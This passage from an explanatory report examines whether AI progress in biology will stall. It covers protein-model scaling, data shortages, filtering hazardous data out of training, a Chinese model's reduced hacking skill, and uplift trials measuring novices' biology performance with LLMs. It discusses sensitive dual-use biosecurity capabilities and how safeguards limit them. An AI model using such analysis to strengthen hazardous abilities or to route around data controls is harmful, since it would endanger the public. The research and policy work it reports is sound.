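Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, since their performance still changes with the data, but this does not show that more data reliably helps. The developers also trained each year's model only once. Given how much random choices in training affected the models that Hou and colleagues compared, some of the yearly ups and downs could be chance.

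The trend was clearer for one well-studied bacterial enzyme with many known relatives, where the correlation rose from about 0.25 in the earliest models to over 0.6 in later ones. A simple statistical method that was also trained on a single laboratory dataset reached about 0.6 regardless of which year's model it started from. Models without laboratory data matched that result only after almost a decade of database growth, and the simple method outperformed all of them when it was given a second or third laboratory dataset.

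Laboratory data also brought large gains across ProteinGym. Training on 10% of the measurements for a protein raised the average correlation to 0.52, and training on 80% raised it to about 0.675. These figures are probably too high, because the data were split at random and the method could be tested on mutations at the same positions it had trained on. When Spinner and colleagues used separate positions for training and testing, more laboratory data still helped, but newer protein models were not consistently better or worse than older ones.

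### Why reviewers expect more from new kinds of data

In *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution*, Wittmann (2026), who works at Microsoft, doubts that larger models will help protein engineering much with current training methods. He argues that protein language models learn the statistical traces that physics and chemistry leave in natural sequences, not the physics and chemistry themselves. If so, they should do worst on functions that don't exist in nature, because no natural sequence reflects them. Sequences also contain no information about whether a scientist wants an enzyme to be more stable or faster, and a mutation that improves one property can worsen the other.

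A test on harmless proteins supports part of this argument. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) reports the effect of changing which letter stands for which amino acid. A method that relies only on patterns of variation should still work with the new labels, just as a sudoku can be solved with letters in place of digits. ESM2 models of every size failed when the relabeling was arbitrary, scoring 0.042 with 8 million parameters and 0.035 with 3 billion. Larger models did better only when the swaps were between chemically similar amino acids. They had apparently learned more about familiar amino acids without learning a more general way to find structure. This is a serious weakness in the models as a theory of proteins, but it matters less in practice because the labels for real proteins stay the same.

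Cai, Kleist and colleagues similarly expect biological AI models in general to improve more through new types of data, and designs that suit them, than through scale alone. Some recent gains fit this view. The protein model SaProt adds information about local structure to each amino acid. GPN-MSA, a DNA model that also takes matching sequences from 100 vertebrate genomes as input, predicts harmful variants better than models that use a single sequence.

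Greater computing power has not guaranteed a more useful model either. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models are trained with about ten times as much computing power as the top specialized protein models, which include AlphaFold.

The evidence is more mixed for models of whole cells. In several studies, simple linear formulas predicted how cells respond to genetic changes at least as well as large models did. But some common ways of scoring these predictions give high scores to a model that predicts the average response every time. With better-calibrated scores, several of the large models beat the simple methods.

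### What carries over to LLMs

The effect of size depends on the task and on whether the model has learned from laboratory results.

| Task | What happens as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Predicting hidden amino acids | Improves predictably |
| Predicting contacts within a protein | Improves, though better data and training can replace some of the size |
| Generating varied proteins | Improves, but each doubling seems to add less |
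| Ranking mutations from sequences alone | Levels off, then often gets worse |
| Ranking mutations after training on laboratory data | Improves |

The scaling wall is not good evidence that LLMs will stop improving at biological planning. The decline comes from using raw probabilities to measure fitness, and LLM developers don't rely on raw probabilities to produce good answers. Hou and colleagues mention a similar effect in text, where people's ratings of sentences peak at a moderate likelihood and fall when the likelihood is very high. But developers train LLMs further on human judgments and on problems with checkable answers, much as aligning large protein models with laboratory data improves them.

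LLMs also learn from different material than protein models do. A scientific paper can explain what a protein does, why an experiment failed and which earlier claim was wrong. A protein sequence contains no such explanations, so a protein model has to infer function from which sequences survived evolution. An LLM can therefore keep learning about biology from text after a protein model has stopped benefiting from more sequences. LLMs are limited too, because text contains only what people have already found out and written down.

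ProGen3's success doesn't transfer to LLMs either. Generating proteins from more families doesn't involve choosing experiments, ordering steps or diagnosing what went wrong, so the variety of proteins a model generates could double every year without making an agent any better at planning.

A plateau in one tool may matter less than the choice of tool when an agent uses both kinds of model. Cai, Kleist and colleagues propose that agents send each question to whichever model suits it and use a simple method when none does. An agent given information about the scaling wall could pick a medium-sized protein model over the largest one and get better results with less compute. Agents also have room to improve at operating such tools, which was the part of the ABLE tests in which no LLM beat the human experts.

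## Could a shortage of data stop the improvement?

A shortage of data is more likely to slow models' progress in biology than to stop it, and it will probably hold back laboratory planning more than computational work. The kind of data can matter as much as the amount. For example, the largest protein models ranked mutations poorly until researchers trained them on laboratory measurements.

Biological planning draws on three kinds of data. There is an enormous amount of public text, such as papers, textbooks and online discussions, but it grows slowly. Structured biological measurements, such as protein sequences and the results of standardized experiments, grow only as fast as laboratories can produce them. The third kind is practical experience that nobody records, including tacit knowledge and unpublished failed experiments. Models can't train on it until someone writes it down or films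 it.

The lack of a record is a weaker barrier than it seems. Leading models outscore expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though its designers tried to avoid questions with answers online. Models can evidently work out much practical knowledge from related text. But the test leaves out experience that virologists couldn't put into words, so its results are a poor guide to whether models can work that out too.

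### When will public text run out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known projection in *Will we run out of data?* and later updated it with figures for 2024. They used the size of Google's index and the average length of a web page to estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130–2,100 trillion). Only 10–40% of web text is good enough for training, but developers can train on it several times. After adjusting for both, they estimated that the useful stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

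The largest training datasets then had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 40-fold increase takes just over four years, so the median estimate for using up the stock was 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary by the same group, gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Even a large error in the estimated stock would change the date only a little, because demand grows so fast. Twice as much text would last about nine months longer, and ten times as much would last about two and a half years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private messages and closed social media could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using that data would also seriously violate users' privacy.

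Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other sources of data before a shortage stopped progress. They also quoted Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate because of insufficient data.

The projected period began this year, and models are still improving. Outsiders can't tell how close developers are to the limit, because many developers don't publish the size of their datasets. Good data seems to be getting scarcer, judging by the market for it. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, tripled its valuation in a year to over $3.5 billion. The shortage is worse in some languages, such as Chinese, which makes up only 1.3% of web content according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. The Chinese government plans to build national AI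 datasets by 2028.

Paying people to write can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But a small amount of expert work can be very useful for a narrow task. In one project 姚 describes, specialists at a New York cancer center wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and labeled 3,200 records to check them. The resulting model identified patients' HER2 status, which helps determine breast cancer treatment, with 93% accuracy.

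### What biologists have measured

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives the main argument for expecting data to limit AI in biology. The rules of the biology it covers are mostly unknown, so models have to learn patterns from large sets of measurements. In chess and Go, the rules are fully known, so a program can play against itself and learn from the results without any outside data.

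The National Academies found that data in the life sciences is fragmented and that little of it is reliable and organized well enough for training, except for DNA and RNA sequences and molecular structures. Few areas of biology outside protein structure have anything like the public database AlphaFold learned from, where researchers had deposited the structures of about 200,000 different proteins in a standard format.

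That database, the Protein Data Bank, has grown from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000, as Cai, Kleist and colleagues note. It has doubled about every three and a half years on average, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

Even the largest biological datasets are small next to the text used to train LLMs. ESM3, for example, trained on about 771 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 LLM. The comparison is loose, because a protein token and a text token don't carry the same amount of information. Many sequences are also near-copies of one another, and a few well-studied groups of organisms supply a large share of the data. Databases contain only what biologists have been able to measure and chosen to study.

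The National Academies therefore treat new datasets as early signs of new abilities. In 2025, they knew of no dataset that could train a biological AI model suitable for the most complex type of misuse they considered.

The argument applies less directly to LLMs. An LLM can plan a standard experiment without having learned the rules of biology, because thousands of papers describe how to do one. Data becomes the limit when a plan depends on a fact that nobody has measured, such as how an unfamiliar cell type will respond to a treatment. An LLM agent can look up published results, reason about them and call a specialized model, but none of these steps supplies the missing measurement.

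### What happens when the data stays fixed

The scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b illustrates what happens when computing power keeps growing but data doesn't. If the model's size (N) grows without limit while the amount of data (D) stays fixed, A/N^a approaches zero and the error (L) approaches E + B/D^b.

Suppose D is 1 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, which describe Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs on general text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the calculation is:

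B/D^b = 2085.43 / (10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 0.085

Remaining error = 1.817 + 0.085 ≈ 1.902

| Parameters | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.085 | 2.063 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.085 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.085 | 1.935 |
| 10 trillion | 0.015 | 0.085 | 1.917 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.085 | 1.902 |

Making the model a thousand times larger, from 10 billion to 10 trillion parameters, lowers the error by 0.146. Any further increase in size, however large, can lower it by only another 0.015. Ten times as much data would reduce the lowest error that a larger model can reach from 1.902 to about 1.854.

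This calculation illustrates a mechanism and is not a prediction about biology. The numbers are uncertain even for general text. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, the floor is similar, at about 1.87, but limited data accounts for 0.18 of it, about twice as much as with the newer constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found the formula unreliable for predicting larger training runs.

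The formula also fits poorly when models train on the same text repeatedly. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on datasets of 100 million to 400 million tokens. According to the formula, less data should reduce accuracy by the same amount in large and small models, but in the experiments it reduced accuracy more in larger models.

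Experiments do confirm that a floor exists. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing power. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorized its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Stronger regularization, which discourages memorization, fixed this. Larger models then did better again, and the error followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

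L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The predicted error stays above 3.43 no matter how large the model is. But when Kim and colleagues combined the predictions of several separately trained models and adjusted the training for this, the limit fell to 3.27 without any new text. The limit therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

### A ceiling or a slower rate

A shortage of data would stop the improvement only if nobody added more data and methods stopped improving. If the amount of data grows slowly, models keep improving, but at a slower rate. The next table applies the same constants to the error caused by limited data.

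| Yearly growth in data | Yearly fall in the error from limited data | Time to halve that error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Never |
| 3% | 1.1% | 64 years |
| 50% | 14% | 4.7 years |
| 140% (2.4-fold) | 27% | 2.2 years |

The 3% row matches an estimate of the growth of web text that Kim and colleagues cite, and the last row matches the past growth of training datasets. If growth slowed from the last row's rate to 3%, the data would still grow exponentially, but the effect on biological risk over the next five years would be almost the same as if the data had hit a true ceiling. Over several decades the effects could differ greatly, because a slow trend leaves time for someone to find a better method or a new source of data.

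### Using the same text again

The easiest way to get more from a dataset is to train on it more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text, but the benefit of further repetition soon faded. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that repetition can at most match having 3 to 15 times as much data, and regard the upper end as impractical.

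Better training methods let models learn more from the same text. Kim and colleagues' best combination of methods did as well as the standard approach would with 5.17 times as much data. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much data, by also training models on copies of the text with random words hidden.

A single 5.17-fold gain would cover less than two years of growth at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year, so researchers would have to keep finding such gains to replace new text permanently. They may be able to, because until recently they had little reason to look. Developers had more text than their computers could process in training, so they worked on saving computing power. But Kim and colleagues' main experiments used tiny datasets and single models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether the full gain would carry over to leading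 models.

One of their results is especially relevant to specialist subjects. They continued training an existing model on a collection of mathematical text. With the better methods, training on 4 billion tokens of this text produced a better model than standard training on all 73 billion. Biology also has many small bodies of specialist writing. If the gain carried over, models could learn much more from them, but they still couldn't learn information that the texts leave out.

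### Text that models write

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies two common kinds, rephrased web pages and newly written "textbooks". *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training recipe. Such text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

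The main danger is model collapse, in which the output of models trained on their own output gradually becomes less like the original data, more uniform and less realistic. This could be particularly harmful in biology, where an unusual organism or an unexpected result may be exactly what a planner needs to know about.

The danger depends on how developers mix the data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, but adds that developers can avoid the worst outcomes by accumulating data carefully and filtering out synthetic text. Leading models have kept improving even though AI-written text has been spreading across the web for several years, so the 0.1% result seems a poor description of training in practice.

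A more basic limit of synthetic text in biology is that it adds no new measurements. A model can explain a paper's findings in ten different ways, which may help another model learn them, but if it adds a plausible claim that the paper didn't make, someone has to test it. The National Academies warn that errors can compound when AI tools produce faulty biological data that enters databases and later models train on it. They recommend recording where each piece of data came from.

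### Learning from attempts that a computer can check

Synthetic data works much better when something independent can check it. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model writes many solutions, a computer runs each one against tests, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject each proof. The model produces its own training data, and the checks filter out most mistakes. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

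Suppose a model needs feedback on 10,000 attempts. If a computer can check one attempt per second, it finishes in under three hours. If each check is a three-week experiment and a laboratory can run 100 at a time, the same feedback takes almost six years.

Biology differs from mathematics in more than speed. A model can in principle solve a mathematical problem by reasoning alone, because the problem states all its assumptions, but in biology some of the assumptions are missing and only an experiment can supply them. Cai, Kleist and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning improves how a model uses the knowledge it can access, but that more reasoning can't replace a missing fact.

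Computers can check an agent's work on some biology tasks. For example, an agent can practice analyzing old datasets with known results, or writing code to reproduce a published figure. Models should keep improving at this kind of work, which makes up a growing share of biological research. Even in laboratory plans, a computer can catch some mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a missing control.

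Developers sometimes use a biological AI model as the checker, training an LLM to give answers that the biological model scores highly. This is fast, but the LLM also learns the checker's errors. If the biological model is wrong about a type of protein, more training makes the LLM more likely to repeat the error.

### Automated laboratories

The most direct remedy is to run more experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, a model chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results help the model choose the next ones. These experiments could target gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas most biological data comes from scientists pursuing their own questions.

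Early results are impressive but narrow. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of recent developments for NTI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a closed loop in a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Experts told Teran that automated laboratories like this can carry out particular procedures but can't switch flexibly between tasks as a human researcher does. A model may therefore learn a great deal about one process from 36,000 experiments but almost nothing about the rest of biology.

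Automation also increases the number of experiments more easily than it increases the speed of learning. A laboratory that ran all 10,000 experiments from the earlier example at once would finish in three weeks, but the model couldn't use the results of some experiments to improve others. If each experiment depends on the one before, a three-week procedure allows only about 17 rounds a year, however many robots the laboratory has.

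For these reasons, a shortage of experimental data is unlikely to put a fixed limit on improvement. Laboratories produce more data every day, and automation will let them add more. Limited data could still make progress in biology much slower than in software, because doubling the number of experiments takes more machines, materials and space.

The experts Teran consulted think this could change within two to five years. They expect continuous cycles in which a model designs molecules, machines test them, and the model is retrained on the results. Gains could then compound quickly and be hard to predict. They also think such systems might remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a design on a computer into something that works.

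### Who would be held back?

Teran calls data a "critical bottleneck" and finds that companies are increasingly overcoming it with private datasets. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, reported large performance gains for its new design system and credited them to unpublished data and methods. Boltz, which develops widely used open models, has agreed to train models on data from the drug company Pfizer. Teran treats groups such as the OpenFold consortium, which released all its training data, as exceptions.

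Public rules do little to reverse the trend. The National Academies note that US companies are not required to deposit privately funded data in national databases. Even publicly funded data may be off limits for training. All of Us, a large US health research program, lets approved researchers analyze its data in a secure online workspace, but at the time of the National Academies' report they could not export trained models from it.

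A shortage of public data would therefore hold back some developers much more than others. University groups and the makers of freely downloadable models would reach the limit first, while companies that own laboratories or can pay for access to other companies' results could keep improving their models. The leading LLM developers are moving into this second group. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery startup, and OpenAI works with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences as well as Ginkgo.

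The division could reduce some risks. Someone who wanted to misuse a model privately would have access only to weaker ones, because developers of the strongest models could check their customers and monitor use. Deliberate limits on hazardous data would aim for a similar effect. But people who can't train a strong model may still be able to use one. Teran reports that more companies now sell biological design services through websites and programming interfaces, so a customer can benefit from private data without seeing it.

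Private data also makes progress harder to measure. Isomorphic Labs, for example, gives outsiders no access to its latest models, so independent evaluators can't test them. If the best biological models stay private, the published trend could level off while those models keep improving.

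## Can withholding data limit hazardous abilities?

Deliberately withholding data is meant to limit only harmful abilities, whereas a natural shortage of data slows helpful ones too. Withholding data on one subject has made small models much worse at that subject while leaving most others intact, and the loss in the withheld subject has been greater in larger models. Separating hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge within the same subject is much harder.

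### Graded levels for new data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Several of the same researchers, including Bloomfield and Pannu, also wrote that AI capabilities will progress exponentially as long as there is enough data. The proposal would withhold the data needed for such progress in a small set of dangerous abilities.

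A dataset's level depends on how much it would probably help an AI model learn such an ability. Level 0 would contain the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. Controls at higher levels would increase from logging who uses the data, to checking users' identities, to approving each use and screening in advance. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

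At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure workspace like the one used by the US health program All of Us. They could take out only results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England, but such systems have not had to support large AI training runs.

The rules would cover only newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board of experts to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Unlike many US research rules, they would also bind scientists without government funding. Other countries would need similar rules, because data crosses borders easily.

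Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses that still need testing. The levels are based on the assumption that a model gains an ability mainly from data closely related to that ability. If models could learn the same ability from unrestricted data, the levels would need revision. They therefore call for systematic tests of how including or excluding particular datasets changes what models can do.

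The levels mainly concern biological AI models. They would affect an LLM's plans only if those plans relied on restricted measurements or on a tool trained on such data. Limiting the knowledge in an LLM means removing text from its training data.

### Filtering a language model's training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several LLMs from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents related to dual-use biology.

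The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. This removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. A more selective version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which checked whether they were about the unwanted subject and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

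O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

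On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though some safeguards added after training lowered scores further. Filtering caused no visible loss in common sense, text comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The unfiltered model was weak because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the standard test. The filter therefore had fairly little knowledge to remove. The questions test facts, so the result doesn't show how much filtering would reduce a model's ability to plan experiments.

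Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while the model kept its useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% on a test and the unfiltered model scores 55%, a fall of this size would bring the filtered model down to about 45%.

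Developers have filtered the training data of some released models in this way. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. But developers reveal few details about their filtering, so outsiders can't tell how much it has limited the leading models. If developers do filter the data for those models heavily, the models' biology scores have risen despite this.

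Filtering might make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests, because it may need to know about a subject to recognize requests about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text, then taught the models to refuse health questions. The filtered models refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and still answered ordinary questions. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

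### Larger models lose more

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing individual words and phrases slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a 7,000-fold increase would take almost ten years. Removing whole documents caused only a 30-fold setback, or less than four years of growth. A filter that judges whole documents is likely to miss, for example, a single paragraph in a report about a flood that describes the disease that followed.

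Filtering set larger models back more. It lowered the scaling-law exponent for medical text, so each increase in computing power removed a smaller share of the error. This is unusual, because most changes to training don't seem to change the exponents.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters after removing specialist text on subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest this happens because a small model improves at every subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model would already have learned that, so more of its improvement would come from specialist knowledge, which the filtered text lacks.

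Protein models show the same pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM2-style models with and without virus proteins in the data. The table shows how much the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects rose as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

| Proteins tested | Gain with all training data | Gain without virus proteins |
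|---|---|---|
| Virus proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Models trained without virus proteins got only 36% of the usual benefit of size on virus proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but almost all of it on other proteins. However, most of the reduction came from a single family of viruses, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

These results are the kind of evidence that Bloomfield and colleagues asked for, though the two groups are not independent, since Maiwald and another researcher worked on both papers. The results support the assumption that a model needs closely related data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, predictions for the others hardly changed. Data controls could therefore target particular families, but they would probably do little to limit predictions for any family the rules left out.

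Filtering is an incomplete safeguard for both LLMs and protein models because it does not permanently remove knowledge or control what information a model gets later. O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with other protections. To make the removal last, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while training models with up to 1 billion parameters, and this lasted better than filtering alone.

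Nobody has shown publicly that the gap keeps widening in the largest models. The biggest LLM in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model of that size might infer more of what its training data left out.

### A comparison from hacking

Moonshot's next model provides some evidence that withholding data can limit hazardous abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing it in October 2026. Moonshot compared three models on its own test of how well they exploit real software flaws.

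| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3. General skill at programming and reasoning apparently made up for much of the missing material, which is plausible because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code. The cuts still doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

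This is a weaker test of filtering than the experiments that trained models from scratch. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as the same base model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. If so, filtering the later training data would not have erased what the base model had already learned about hacking.

K3's low score may be partly due to missing training data. The Decoder suggests that K3 might have learned mostly from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced requests about cyberattacks. That could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. The US government has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way, but this explanation for K3's score is still a hypothesis.

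Even if general ability makes up for missing data in hacking, it may do so less in biology. A hacking agent can rediscover much of what its training data left out by testing ideas on a computer, but missing biological facts often have to come from laboratory experiments.

Filtering would probably weaken a model's ability to plan biology experiments less than it weakens scores on factual tests, because planning uses general reasoning as well as specific facts. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that models can often make up for missing text when they diagnose a common laboratory problem, but probably less easily when they need one specific measurement. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well on general tendencies such as producing insulting text.

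### Can anyone define risky data?

The National Academies object that risky data is hard to define. Researchers can rarely tell which features of the training data led a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore can't identify in advance which data to remove so that a model can't predict what makes a virus more harmful but can still predict whether a virus used in a vaccine is harmless.

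The main remaining option is to exclude large amounts of data. The National Academies consider this impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the best models depend on as much training data as possible. They would rather the government treat good biological data as a national asset and make more of it available.

Work on language models supports the first part of this objection. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so neither keyword lists nor broad removal can separate them. It proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and marking them so the model learns what to refuse. This protects useful knowledge but also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model.

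Labeling mistakes make filtering less effective. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data, the filter missed many of the documents it should have removed. The filtered models then predicted text on the unwanted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computing power. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor filter can work if it removes more text than necessary, but the National Academies warn against such broad exclusion.

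Bloomfield and colleagues avoid part of the problem by controlling who uses the data. Their scheme would still let approved vaccine researchers train models on restricted data, so nobody would have to separate the data behind harmful predictions from the data behind useful ones. The board would still have to decide which datasets to restrict, but it could base its rules on observable features, such as a study's subject and the amount of data.

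Roland and colleagues propose something similar for LLMs. Their method stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for trusted users. In their experiments, it suppressed unwanted subjects about as well as filtering did, with one training run instead of five. They caution that clean separation may be impossible when a sensitive ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

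Removing all virus proteins from the training data of protein models barely affected their predictions for other proteins, which suggests that excluding a large body of data doesn't have to damage research in general. Virologists would still lose the predictions they need unless they had access to the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this access can be slow. US government committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, so the proposal includes deadlines and appeals.

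The National Academies' objection is therefore stronger against filtering a public LLM's training text than against narrow controls on new data. Those controls, however, leave existing data available, so they could slow the growth of hazardous abilities but not reverse it. Other safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would have to deal with what models can already do.

The controls would cover a growing share of the data. If a type of data doubled every three and a half years, as the Protein Data Bank has on average, data created under the controls would make up 18% of the total after one year, 50% after three and a half years and 75% after seven.

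## Do better test scores mean more success in the laboratory?

As models' test scores have risen, people using the models have given better written answers, but nobody has yet shown a similar gain in the laboratory. In 2025, novices with LLMs did several times better on biology questions than novices with only the internet. In a laboratory trial that year using models of the same generation, 5% of novices with LLMs completed the main set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without.

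### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares how well people do with an LLM and the internet to how well a control group does with only the internet. The control group matters because a search engine can already find much of what an LLM tells its users. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, criticize an early study that had no control group. The study concluded that LLMs would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but its student participants might have learned as much by searching the internet.

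Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so differences in patience, dexterity or prior knowledge even out on average. In a good trial, they also register the main outcome in advance so they can't pick the most striking result afterward. The people who judge the samples don't know which group produced them.

Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. Because luck affects who succeeds, they add a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of trials. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with an LLM and 10 of 100 succeed without one. The ratio is 2, but the interval runs from 0.99 to 4.1, so the LLM might have had no effect or quadrupled the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow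 to 1.6 to 2.5.

### Trials on a computer

Peppin and colleagues review two of the first trials with a control group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a language model. In one, by the research organization RAND, 45 people took part in planning exercises. The other, by OpenAI, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs. It used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

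Later models have helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with LLMs, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's summary describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of their odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

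On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, which may have given the novices an advantage.

On most of the tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. In molecular biology, for example, they scored 25.3% with LLMs, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. They were also overconfident. When novices with LLMs said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Such overconfidence does more harm in a laboratory than on a test, because acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

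The design was weaker than a fully randomized trial. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Alternating allows for differences between people, but ten is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and typically did one programming task each.

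Novices did no better with LLMs on one long problem, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, LLMs help novices partly by finding the right source.

LLMs also seem to help experts with written work. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists with an LLM scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

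### The largest laboratory trial

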